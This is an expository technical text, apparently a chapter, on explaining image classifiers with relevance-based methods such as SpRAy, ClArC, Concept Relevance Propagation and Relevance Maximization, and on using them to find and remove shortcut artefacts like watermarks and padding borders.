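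The two tag clusters represent the same strategy. They probably separated because shrinking tall and wide images to the same square grid changes the shape and position of the tag. The number of clusters may therefore not equal the number of strategies, so a person still has to interpret the result.

A cluster shows that heatmaps are alike, but proving that the classifier depends on a feature requires changing the image. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The positive relevance in the corner vanished, while the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. Across the test images, it detected a considerably larger share of the horses with tags than of those without. The neural network's output hardly changed when they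 removed the tag.

The heatmaps showed that only the Fisher-vector classifier relied on the hurdles. The network relied on the horse and rider, which photographers had often caught from the front in mid-jump. Comparing the classifiers' success rates would have suggested that both relied on the hurdles, because both found more of the horses in pictures with hurdles.

Clustering the heatmaps isolated the tag because the classifier gave it so much weight, while clustering the photographs did not because the tag covers only a few pixels. SpRAy finds images that the classifier handles in a similar way, rather than unusual images.

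The network may have used more than one strategy to recognise horses, even though its horse heatmaps formed a single cluster. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so two heatmaps that highlight a horse's head in different places can be as far apart as heatmaps that highlight different parts of the animal. A tag that is always in the same corner is much easier for SpRAy to detect. The method has the same alignment problem as averaging, although dividing the image into coarser cells reduces it somewhat.

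### The aeroplane border

SpRAy also revealed the padding artefact that manual inspection had missed. In the neural network's results, the eigenvalues for the "aeroplane" class had unusually large gaps, and one small cluster contained images whose relevance was concentrated at the top and bottom edges.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had made each photograph square by repeating its outermost pixels, which turned a clear sky into plain blue bands above and below the picture. To test whether the network relied on these bands, they compared this padding with five alternatives: mirroring the picture at its edges, cropping it to a square, and filling the space with sky blue, a random colour or random noise.

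All five alternatives lowered the average aeroplane score of aeroplane pictures. Noise lowered it most and sky blue least, as expected if the network had learned to associate plain, sky-coloured borders with aeroplanes. Adding such borders to pictures without aeroplanes raised their aeroplane score, especially when the borders were at the top and bottom, while adding noise lowered it.

Most of the network's relevance for aeroplanes was on the aeroplanes themselves rather than the border, which may be why its use of the border was easy to miss. Even so, Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that a camera pointed at an empty sky could cause many false alarms.

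SpRAy also found clusters within single games of Breakout and Video Pinball, where alignment is less of a problem because the screen layout is fixed. In Breakout, one cluster of heatmaps came from early in the game, when the wall was mostly intact, and another from the end, when the ball was bouncing above it. The pinball heatmaps formed three main clusters. One came from a phase when the network moved the ball through a target at the top right exactly four times. The other two came from a later phase when the ball repeatedly went up and down through a target at the top left. Clustering the screen images alone produced many more small groups, because the screen changes constantly even when the strategy stays the same.

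### Ranking a thousand classes

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* therefore adds a score, based on Fisher discriminant analysis, for how clearly the heatmaps of a class separate into clusters. This technique compares the distance between clusters with the spread within each one.

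In one dimension, the comparison is the ratio of between-cluster scatter to within-cluster scatter. Suppose one cluster has points at 0 and 1, and another has points at 9 and 10. The cluster means, 0.5 and 9.5, are each 4.5 from the overall mean, so the between-cluster scatter is $2 \times 4.5^2 = 40.5$. Each point is 0.5 from its own cluster mean, so the within-cluster scatter is $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, and the ratio is 40.5. If the first cluster instead had points at 0 and 4, and the second had points at 6 and 10, the ratio would be only 18/16, or about 1.1.

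The study calculates separability $R$ in the spectral embedding for a set $\mathbb{K}$ of different clusterings and averages the results:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

Averaging removes the need to choose a single number of clusters for each class. A class with a high $\tau$ is worth inspecting.

The researchers first tested the score on handwritten digits. They trained ten networks, each on data in which a fifth of the images of one digit had a distinctive colour. To find out whether a network had learned the colour, they coloured every validation image. The score was high for six digits. For five of these, the network's accuracy was 98 to 99% on normal images but below 30% on coloured ones. For the sixth, the digit 1, the colour caused comparatively little confusion. For the digit 8, the score was close to zero, although the network often mistook coloured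 images of other digits for an 8. So the score detected most of the learned artefacts but missed at least one.

For ImageNet, the researchers checked by eye whether classes contained possible artefacts. The score $\tau$ was a good indicator of artefacts among the 20 classes where it was highest. It was little better than chance among the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 random ones, and a few artefacts turned up in the low-scoring classes. A high score is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but classes without one may still contain artefacts. The check relied on the researchers' own judgement of what belonged to a class.

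The clusters they found included:

- a watermark in the corner of garbage truck pictures
- mannequin heads in pictures of stoles
- Chinese characters across the middle of carton pictures, and a second watermark in the bottom right corner
- many nearly identical pictures of laptop lids, rendered from the same angle on a white background.

The second carton watermark also appeared in many other classes, so it may not have been a strong cue for cartons.

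A simpler way to find artefacts would be to look for unusual activations, without computing relevance. The study tested one such method, Spectral Signature, on two datasets of small photographs, some marked with a grey patch. In one dataset, the patch was on a tenth of all images, and the researchers had changed the labels of these images to "airplane", a deliberate attack known as a backdoor. In the other, the patch was on a quarter of the real aeroplane images. Spectral Signature identified the relabelled images perfectly but did barely better than chance on the real aeroplanes with the patch. The relabelled images were easier to find because a cat labelled "airplane" stands out among aeroplanes even without the patch. This result shows that Clever Hans cues are hard to find by searching for unusual activations. The comparison did not include SpRAy, so it doesn't show whether SpRAy would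 have found them.

### Clustering in hidden layers

A cluster analysis can also use the relevance of hidden units instead of pixels. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* applied SpRAy at several depths of VGG16, a widely used image classifier, with 2 to 32 clusters. To find which cluster contributed most to a class's separability score, the researchers left out one cluster at a time and recalculated the score.

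The layer that separated the clusters best depended on the class. Laptops and mountain bikes separated most clearly at the input, where the main clusters showed the rendered laptop lids and pictures with a grey border and watermark, respectively. Swimming trunks separated best in an intermediate layer, where the two clusters that contributed most contained ordinary pictures of trunks. The third showed male upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but are not part of them. Automatically treating the most separate cluster as an artefact would have removed valid evidence, so the researchers conclude that the final decision needs human judgement.

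Hidden layers can represent a feature, such as an upper body, even when its pixels vary from image to image. But an analysis that keeps each channel's values at separate positions still depends to some extent on where the feature appears. Later methods avoid this by summing each channel's relevance over all positions before clustering.

### Removing the artefact from the network

Once a person has identified an artefact, the members of its cluster can serve as examples for correcting the network. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduces two ways to do this under the name Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). Both start with a description of the artefact, which for a watermark can be the pixels themselves. In a hidden layer, the description is a unit vector $v$, called a concept activation vector, found by training a linear classifier to tell the activations of images with the artefact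 from those of images without it.

Both versions can then use the same formula to change the activations $a$ of an image:

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^\top (a - z)$$

This replaces the part of $a$ that lies along $v$ with the same part of a reference point $z$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a layer has two units, with $v = (1, 0)$, and an image with the artefact has activations (3, 5). If $z$ is the average activation of the clean images, say (0.5, 4), the result is (0.5, 5), which removes the artefact and keeps the second activation.

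Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts this step into the trained network, with the average of the clean images as $z$. It is quick because the network needs no retraining, but it assumes that $v$ contains only the artefact. If a valid feature partly lies in the same direction, the projection removes that part too.

Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) instead adds the artefact to training images of all classes and retrains the network. The artefact no longer indicates a particular class, so the network has to rely on other features. To do this in a hidden layer, the researchers added the artefact direction to half of the training samples, mixing it in equal parts with the original activations, and retrained only the layers above.

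Before correction with A-ClArC, some networks' accuracy on the digits fell to about 10% when every image was coloured. Afterwards, all the networks were about 99% accurate on coloured images, nearly matching their accuracy on the normal test set.

The results on ImageNet varied by artefact. The researchers retrained the network for ten epochs on 100 classes, once with A-ClArC and once without, and then added each artefact to all validation images. With the cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle added, the ordinary network's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected network kept about 50%. The correction clearly helped with the Chinese characters on cartons and slightly with the mannequin heads. It made little difference for the garbage truck watermark, because adding the watermark hardly affected either network. This artefact formed a clear cluster with high relevance but changed few predictions,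 so a distinct cluster is not evidence that an artefact has a large effect.

A-ClArC was more successful in hidden layers. The correction did not change accuracy on the original images, but it made the network far more accurate when the researchers added the artefact direction to every image. This test is partly circular because it uses the same direction as the correction. If that direction does not capture the artefact, the network can pass the test and still rely on the artefact. The researchers therefore also compared heatmaps from before and after the correction. Relevance decreased on the jigsaw pattern, the grey border and the mannequin heads, but only on parts of a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas, a kind of wind instrument. The best layer to correct again depended on the artefact. It was the input for the jigsaw pattern and a deep layer for the mannequin heads.

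The study also applied P-ClArC to ImageNet, the ISIC 2019 skin lesion images, and the Adience face photographs. For Adience, the aim was to make the network fairer as well as more robust.

### Using clusters as labels

Several methods for correcting networks require labels that show which images contain the misleading feature, but these labels are rarely available in practice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested whether SpRAy could supply them. The study compared corrections using the true labels with corrections using SpRAy's labels.

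The tasks were deliberately difficult. Four of the five datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and the misleading feature agreed with the class in 98% of the images of one class or both. Each exceptional combination, such as a smiling face with a faint watermark, therefore had only ten images, eight for training and two for validation. The misleading features were:

- the brightness of the background in artificial pictures of squares
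- the opacity of a watermark on photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces
- gender, in a task about blond hair
- the colouring of tissue images from two hospitals, in a task about cancer
- the size of ovarian follicles, in a task about their maturity.

The follicle data came from a real medical dataset of 1,507 images with a natural imbalance. The other four datasets each had two versions, making nine in all.

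Delzer and Bender obtained usable labels for five of the nine versions, but not for either version of the blond hair task or for one version each of the smile and cancer tasks. The table shows the percentage of SpRAy's assignments to the rare groups that were correct, and the accuracy of the networks before and after correction. Accuracy is the average over the four combinations of class and misleading feature, so the rare combinations count as much as the common ones. RR-ClArC is a later version of ClArC that retrains the network with a penalty for responding to changes along the artefact direction.

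| Dataset | Correct labels in rare groups | Uncorrected | P-ClArC, true labels | P-ClArC, SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, both classes | 100 and 82 | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Squares, one class | 100 | 68.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Smiles, both classes | 20 and 58 | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| Cancer, one class | 82 | 75.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
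| Follicles | 76 and 63 | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

SpRAy worked well for the squares, where the misleading feature was simple and easy to see. For one of the rare groups in the smile task, it selected 30 images, but only six belonged to that group. P-ClArC, using SpRAy's labels, still improved the network on all five datasets, though by only about one percentage point on the cancer task. RR-ClArC made the follicle network worse.

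Small differences in the table mean little. For the squares with both classes affected, RR-ClArC scored seven points higher with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, even though the two sets of labels were almost identical. Delzer and Bender attribute such fluctuations mainly to the validation set, which was too small for choosing reliably between different versions of a corrected network.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which needs no such labels, most consistently gave the best results. It alters images until the network changes its decision, and a teacher then checks whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. CFKD reached 94.5% on the first squares dataset and 79.6% on the smiles, but it did not improve the network in the cancer task shown in the table. Its advantage is partly due to the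 teacher, which the other methods did not have. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. Bender also helped develop CFKD, and both authors work at the Technical University of Berlin, as do several of the researchers behind SpRAy and ClArC, so the study is not a fully independent test of either approach.

The clustering also required much more manual work than the description of SpRAy suggests. Algorithms such as k-means almost never produced usable labels, possibly because the groups differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender instead drew the clusters by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps in ViRelAy, a program that displays the image and heatmap for each point. Its companion, CoRelAy, performs the calculations. UMAP separated groups more sharply than t-SNE but tended to split the largest group into several pieces, which could be mistaken for separate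 strategies.

The choice of layer mattered most. For the squares, an intermediate layer separated bright and dark backgrounds much better than the last layer before the output, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last layers. Clearer heatmaps did not reliably give better clusters. On the squares, heatmaps that looked poor often produced very good clusters, and on the faces, clear heatmaps could produce poor ones. Good clustering seemed to depend more on heatmaps being similar within each group and different between groups than on how readable any single heatmap was.

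SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a different feature from the one Delzer and Bender wanted. In the cancer task, it picked out images with a black bar, which appeared only in the healthy tissue class. In the blond hair task, it often grouped faces by background colour. These clusters were useless as labels for hospital or gender, but they may have revealed other shortcuts the networks had learned, which SpRAy was designed to find. The researchers could not check this because they had no true labels for these features. Even though they knew what to look for with the features they had chosen, on some datasets they found acceptable clusters only after extensive tuning. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced the results.

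## Tracing relevance through one internal concept at a time

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) splits one LRP heatmap into separate heatmaps for the channels inside the network. Clustering can find images with similar heatmaps, but a person still has to guess which feature the network recognised in the highlighted area. CRP narrows down the possibilities by showing which channels the relevance passed through. Achtibat and colleagues, who introduced the method, treat each channel as the detector of one concept. A concept here is a pattern the channel responds to, whether or not people have a word for it.

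### Masking the backward pass

LRP masks the network's outputs so that only the chosen class keeps its relevance, and CRP applies the same masking to hidden layers. When the backward pass reaches a chosen layer, CRP keeps the relevance of the selected channels, sets the rest to zero and continues down to the input.

Let $\theta$ be the conditions set in higher layers, including the class, and let $\theta_l$ be the channels selected in layer $l$. The relevance that a unit in channel $j$ of this layer passes to unit $i$ below it is:

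$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc} \, R_j(x \mid \theta)$$

Here $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if $j$ is the selected channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. The fraction comes from LRP-0, and other propagation rules can replace it. Layers without a condition let all relevance through. If the analyst selects several channels in one layer, CRP keeps the relevance that passed through any of them. If the analyst selects channels in several layers, CRP keeps only the relevance that passed through a selected channel in each of those layers.

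Adding up a conditional heatmap gives the concept's total relevance for the prediction. Adding up only the pixels in a region $\mathcal{I}$ gives its relevance there:

$$R(x \mid \theta) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathcal{I}}(x \mid \theta) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} R_i(x \mid \theta)$$

In the two-input network, the ordinary heatmap for the input (1, 2) is (0, 5). The heatmap conditioned on $h_1$ is (2, 4), and the one conditioned on $h_2$ is (−2, 1). These two maps add up to the ordinary one, and their totals, 6 and −1, are the relevances of the two hidden units. If the region contains only $x_1$, the regional relevances of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are +2 and −2, so CRP shows two contributions that cancel in the ordinary heatmap.

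The totals match the hidden relevances because LRP-0 conserves relevance. With the epsilon rule and $\epsilon = 1$, $h_1$ has a relevance of 5 in the hidden layer, but its heatmap adds up to 3.75. Under a rule that loses relevance, a concept's total depends on the layer where the analyst sums it.

A concept's total relevance can also differ from what the heatmap suggests. Achtibat and colleagues found that, in one picture of a dog, a fur channel contributed more to the score than an eye channel, although the ordinary heatmap was brightest around the eye. The fur channel's relevance was spread thinly over many pixels, while the eye channel's covered only a few, and a snout channel added more relevance in the same place.

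CRP needs an extra backward pass for each condition, but an ordinary pass already ranks the channels by relevance, so the analyst can limit the extra passes to the highest-ranked ones. Computing conditional heatmaps for all 512 channels of one layer took only 8 to 12 seconds on a single graphics processor.

The ordinary heatmap for the Northern Flicker highlighted the head without showing why. Achtibat and colleagues displayed the five most relevant channels in one layer and used reference samples, which are dataset images chosen to represent a channel, to judge what each one responded to. The channels for red spots and black eyes had their relevance on the head. Two channels for dotted textures had theirs on the torso, and a channel for stripes and elongated dots had its relevance on the wings. The dots contributed most to the prediction, so the markings on the body mattered more than the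 ordinary heatmap suggested.

### Concept atlases

A concept atlas combines the conditional heatmaps into one picture. Software divides the image into superpixels, which are small patches of similar-looking pixels, and CRP calculates each channel's relevance in every patch. The atlas colours each patch by its most relevant channel and adds dots in the colour of the second most relevant. For the Northern Flicker, the red-spot channel ranked second in part of the tail, where the bird has a thin red stripe that is easy to overlook.

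An analyst can also pick a region of an image and list the most relevant channels in it. In a picture of a stork, the top three channels at the beak responded to shades of red, while those at the wing responded to fine lines and woolly textures.

A list of the most relevant channels can expose a doubtful strategy. When a network classified a picture of a man standing in water as "swimming trunks", the five most relevant channels in one layer responded to upper bodies, skin, hair and water. None seemed to respond to the trunks. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* had found a cluster of male upper bodies in the same class, so both methods point to an association between upper bodies and that class.

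An atlas colours each patch by its most relevant channel, but doesn't show how much that channel or any other contributed. In a picture of a tabby cat, the most relevant channel responded to cat-like heads and fur, but accounted for only 5.8% of the total relevance. A patch can therefore take the colour of a channel that contributed little more than many others.

### Measuring reliance on the background

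The region can also be everything outside an object. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) used this to study networks that locate objects, either by assigning a class to every pixel (segmentation) or by drawing a box around each object (detection). Ordinary heatmaps for these networks often resemble the predicted outline or box, so they add little information.

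L-CRP changes only the start of CRP's backward pass. For segmentation, it gives a relevance of 1 to every output pixel that the network assigned to the class being explained and 0 to the others. For detection, it starts from the class score of a single bounding box.

Dreyer and colleagues calculate a context score for each concept and class, which is the average share of the concept's positive relevance that falls outside the object:

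$$C_c = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_{i \notin O_k} R_i^+(x_k \mid c)}{\sum_i R_i^+(x_k \mid c)}$$

Here $O_k$ is the area of the object in image $x_k$, and $R_i^+(x_k \mid c)$ is the positive part of the relevance that passes through concept $c$ to pixel $i$. If a concept has a relevance of 6 inside the box and 2 outside, its score for that image is 0.25. The same concept can have very different scores for different classes. For example, one channel in the detection network YOLOv6 responded to a wavy texture, which appeared in the blankets on beds but in the water around boats.

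To check the scores, the researchers replaced or blended the backgrounds with grey, random colours or noise and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. A concept with a high context score should change a lot. They compared L-CRP with scores taken directly from the hidden layer's relevance or activation maps, which have a lower resolution:

| Context score from | Correlation, UNet | Correlation, DeepLabV3+ | Correlation, YOLOv5 | Correlation, YOLOv6 | Typical error, all models |
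|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-CRP heatmaps | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Hidden relevance | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Hidden activation | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Activations had the largest error because they overestimated the use of the background. For example, a channel for giraffe skin was active on every giraffe in a picture, but its relevance for one bounding box was mostly on the giraffe in that box. Except in YOLOv5, L-CRP was only slightly better than the hidden relevance maps, so most of the benefit came from using relevance rather than tracing it back to the pixels.

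Using the scores, the researchers found several cases of background bias in YOLOv6. Channels for dog features were relevant to detecting frisbees, and when the researchers painted a dog out of one picture, the network no longer detected the frisbee. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one. The average effect was therefore much weaker than one would expect from the single picture.

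Setting the network's person channels to zero lowered its surfboard score more than setting its surfboard channels to zero lowered its person score. This is probably because 97% of surfboards in the training data appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. In some images, removing just three background channels made the network miss the surfboard.

### Composition graphs

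CRP can also show which lower-layer channels a concept consists of in a particular prediction. It adds up all the relevance that passes from channel $j$ in one layer to channel $i$ in the layer below, over every pair of positions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta) = \sum_{u,v} \sum_{p,q} R_{(u,v,i) \leftarrow (p,q,j)}(x \mid \theta)$$

The pairs $(p,q)$ and $(u,v)$ are positions in the upper and lower layers. A composition graph shows the largest of these flows as lines between channels, with wider lines for larger shares.

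Achtibat and colleagues illustrate this with channel 102 in a late layer of VGG-16, which they called "animal on branch". The network had classified a picture of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. They followed the two largest flows of relevance at each step through two lower layers and found channels for horizontal pieces of wood, brown knobbly textures, colourful feathers and colourful threads. The channel drew on separate evidence for the branch and the bird.

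A graph that covers several layers needs more than one backward pass. A pass conditioned only on channel 102 gives the relevance of every channel two layers down, but it sums the relevance that arrives through all the channels in between. To separate these contributions, CRP runs another pass for each intermediate channel, conditioned on both channel 102 and that channel.

The graph describes a single image. The same channel may respond to fur instead of feathers in another image, so one graph doesn't show how the network generally builds the concept. Showing this would require comparing or averaging the flows over many images.

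Following the largest flow at each step can also miss the strongest pair of channels. Suppose channel A has a relevance of 10 and receives 2.5 from each of four lower channels, while channel B has a relevance of 6 and receives 5 from one lower channel. A search that starts with the most relevant upper channel picks A and finds only pairs with a flow of 2.5, missing the pair that includes B, which has a flow of 5.

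### Joint, marginal and conditional relevance

In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) point out this weakness and propose a way to score combinations of units directly. Their framework treats relevance much like probability. The basic quantity is the relevance of a walk, a route through the network that includes one unit from every layer. The relevances of all walks add up to 1, and the relevance of any set of units is the sum of the relevances of the walks that pass through it.

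The joint relevance of two units in different layers is the sum over all walks through both. The marginal relevance of one unit is the sum over all walks through it. Conditional relevance is the ratio of the two:

$$R(a \mid b) = \frac{R(a, b)}{R(b)}$$

The ordinary LRP heatmap gives the joint relevance of each pixel and the chosen output, while CRP gives the joint relevance of a pixel, a hidden unit and the output.

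The two-input network has four walks. Dividing their relevances by the output score of 5 gives the normalised values. The last column shows the joint contribution, which Xiong and colleagues use to test joint relevance by removing units from the network:

| Walk to the output | Relevance before normalising | Joint relevance | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 through h1 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| x2 through h1 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
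| x1 through h2 | −2 | −0.4 | −1 |
| x2 through h2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

The marginal relevance of $h_1$ is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and that of $h_2$ is −0.2. The conditional relevance of $x_2$ given $h_1$ is 0.8/1.2, so two thirds of the relevance passing through $h_1$ came from $x_2$.

Unlike probability, relevance can be negative. A unit's marginal relevance can exceed 1, as that of $h_1$ does, and a joint relevance can exceed the marginal relevance of one of its members. Because the marginal relevance of $x_1$ is zero and cannot be divided by, the framework sets any relevance conditional on $x_1$ to zero. This would hide the two routes through which $x_1$ acts, although the joint relevances show them.

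For two sets of units, $S$ and $T$, the joint contribution is:

$$C(S, T) = f(x) - f(x \setminus S) - f(x \setminus T) + f(x \setminus S \cup T)$$

Here $f(x \setminus S)$ is the output after setting the units in $S$ to zero. For $x_1$ and $h_1$, this gives 5 − 4 − (−1) + 0 = 2, the same as the relevance. For $x_1$ and $h_2$, it gives 5 − 4 − 6 + 4 = −1, while the relevance is −2. They differ because the sum inside $h_2$ would be −1 without $x_1$, but the ReLU stops its output at zero, so removing $x_1$ has only half the effect that the relevance implies.

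Xiong and colleagues calculated the correlation between joint relevance and joint contribution in a small digit classifier and in VGG-16, using 100 random ImageNet pictures for the latter. They compared it with three simpler scores, which added up the units' separate relevances, added up their activations, or measured the effect of removing all the units together:

| Score | Digits, two layers | Digits, three layers | VGG-16, channels | VGG-16, clusters |
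|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Sum of LRP relevances | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Removal | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Sum of activations | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Joint relevance was clearly the best predictor of interactions between individual units or channels, but the alternatives were weak baselines because none of them isolates an interaction. Adding two separate relevances, for example, gives a high score to any two important channels, even if neither feeds the other. Joint relevance itself correlated only moderately with the joint contributions in VGG-16.

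The pairs of channels with the highest joint relevance often corresponded to a specific part of the object. In three example pictures, the strongest pairs highlighted a bird's head, whales' fins and the body of a tench, a kind of fish. The ordinary heatmaps did not separate these parts from the other evidence.

Normalisation matters most when inputs enter the network at different depths. Xiong and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, on 100-step sequences in which only step 80 determined the class. Normalised relevance was highest at step 80. Without normalisation, relevance exploded at the earliest steps, because the rule they chose can multiply total relevance by 1.5 at every layer. Common LRP rules already conserve relevance at least approximately, so normalisation usually makes less difference with them.

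### The user study

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people could use CRP to tell if a network relied on a known artefact, a black border around the image. They trained two versions of VGG-16. In one, the border appeared only on training images from 30 classes, so it could help the network predict the class. In the other, it appeared on every training image, so it could not help.

All the test images had the border. The researchers chose examples in which cropping it lowered the first network's class score by at least 20% and changed the second network's score by less than 2%. The average changes were 31.2% and 0.3%.

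They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Participants needed no knowledge of artificial intelligence. Each saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and had to say whether the border had affected the prediction. The true positive rate is the percentage of affected predictions that they correctly identified, and the true negative rate is the equivalent for unaffected predictions. Guessing would give 50% for both.

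| Method | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference samples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants who used CRP were significantly more accurate overall than those who used any other method, including ordinary LRP and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Grad-CAM came second. Its users detected the border's influence fairly often but also reported it in nearly half of the cases where it had almost none. CRP users made this mistake in about a quarter of such cases.

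Participants rated CRP lowest for clarity, and Integrated Gradients and LRP highest. Those using Integrated Gradients were also the most confident in their answers, although they did no better than chance. An explanation's apparent clarity is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, at least for this task. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the additional information in CRP may have overwhelmed some participants.

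The study compared complete displays, not just heatmaps. Participants in the CRP group saw the four most relevant concepts in one layer, each with a heatmap, reference samples and a suggested text label. The labels or reference samples could account for much of CRP's advantage. Comparing CRP with and without them would show how much the conditional heatmaps contributed.

The statistical uncertainty may also be larger than reported. The margins, such as ±2.4 percentage points for CRP's true positive rate, are what 175 independent answers would give, but the answers came from only 25 people. Achtibat and colleagues chose the number of participants so that the differences in accuracy would be significant. If they chose it after looking at the answers, the evidence is weaker than the tests indicate.

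The results are good evidence that lay people can use this display to check for an artefact they already know about. The participants did not have to discover the border or decide whether it was a legitimate feature, and the examples left out networks that relied on it only slightly. Finding an unknown shortcut is harder, and subject experts might perform differently with any of the methods. Achtibat and colleagues also list participants' prior knowledge and training as topics for further research.

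### Does one channel carry one concept?

CRP can be computed for any channel, whatever the channel responds to. The result can be interpreted as the relevance of a concept only if the channel responds to that concept and no other channel shares it. Achtibat and colleagues assume this for simplicity, but acknowledge that sets of channels generally encode a concept together.

In one of the researchers' own examples, channel 361 in a late layer of VGG-16 was highly relevant to a watermark on a picture of a safe. When they searched the dataset for other images in which the channel was relevant, they found similar watermarks in classes such as whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The network also used the channel for the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs. All of these contain thin, pale lines, so the channel may detect a single visual pattern. Because that pattern is an artefact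 in some classes and valid evidence in others, removing the channel would affect both.

Another channel is harder to describe as a single pattern because its reference samples included both grey cars and the coarse skin of alligators. High relevance for this channel doesn't show which of the two the network recognised, although the position of the relevance in the image may help.

Several channels can also respond to similar things. Achtibat and colleagues compared channels by their activations and found a group that responded to buttons and keys. Four of these channels differed in relevance, although they seemed redundant because they were active in similar places on pictures of a remote control and a laptop. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost exactly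 reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance for either class but was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four into one button concept would have hidden how the network distinguished the classes. The researchers used only one picture per class, so their example shows that similar channels can have different roles, but not how often they do.

When several channels share a concept, ranking them separately makes the concept look less important than it is. Suppose three channels respond to fur and each have a relevance of 4, while one channel responds to eyes and has a relevance of 5. The eye channel ranks first, although fur contributes 12 in total. CRP can select all three fur channels at once and give the correct total, but the analyst has to know that they belong together.

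The most relevant channels are not always easy to interpret. For a picture of a koala, four of the top five channels in one layer had their relevance on the face, and Achtibat and colleagues could not tell what each contributed. Listing only a few channels also leaves out much of the relevance. With the gamma rule, Dreyer and colleagues needed between 18% and 42% of the channels, depending on the network, to account for 80% of it. The networks could have used many separate concepts or spread each concept over many channels, and it isn't possible to tell which from the percentages alone.

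Many channels in VGG-16 are highly correlated, so in one experiment Xiong and colleagues grouped image positions instead of using individual channels. They divided the positions in each layer into eight clusters with similar activations across all its channels. For a goldfish, the strongest combinations of clusters separated the upper body, the lower body and the background. But joint relevance predicted the effect of removing clusters only slightly better than simpler scores did, with a correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.34 for the best simpler score. Other methods combine the channels into directions, so a concept can be a weighted mixture of many channels.

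## Finding out what an internal unit stands for

A conditional heatmap shows where a channel's relevance lies in one picture, but one picture is seldom enough to show what the channel responds to. Researchers therefore look for what the channel's reference samples have in common, although other methods synthesise images instead. What they find depends on how they choose the samples, because the images that activate a channel most are not always the ones in which the network uses it most.

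### Choosing by activation or by relevance

Activation Maximization picks the images in which a unit is most active. A convolutional channel has an activation $a_i$ at every position $i$, so the analyst first has to reduce these to one number per image, usually their sum or their maximum:

$$T^{\mathrm{act}}_{\mathrm{sum}}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x) \qquad\qquad T^{\mathrm{act}}_{\mathrm{max}}(x) = \max_i a_i(x)$$

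Achtibat and colleagues proposed Relevance Maximization (RelMax), which uses relevance in place of activation:

$$T^{\mathrm{rel}}_{\mathrm{sum}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta) \qquad\qquad T^{\mathrm{rel}}_{\mathrm{max}}(x) = \max_i R_i(x \mid \theta)$$

With either method, the analyst sorts the dataset by the chosen number and keeps the top few images as reference samples. The conditions $\theta$ include the class being explained, so the same channel can have different reference samples for different classes.

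The sum and the maximum favour different images. For example, a channel might have activations of 9, 0, 0 and 0 at four positions in one image and 3 at all four positions in another. The maximum ranks the first image higher (9 against 3), but the sum ranks the second higher (12 against 9). The maximum tends to pick out small, strong patterns, while the sum tends to pick out textures that cover much of the picture.

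Activation and relevance can also rank images in opposite orders. Suppose a unit with activation $a$ feeds an output $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75a - b)$, where $b$ is the activation of another unit:

| Image | a | b | u | Context of a | Relevance of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 3 |

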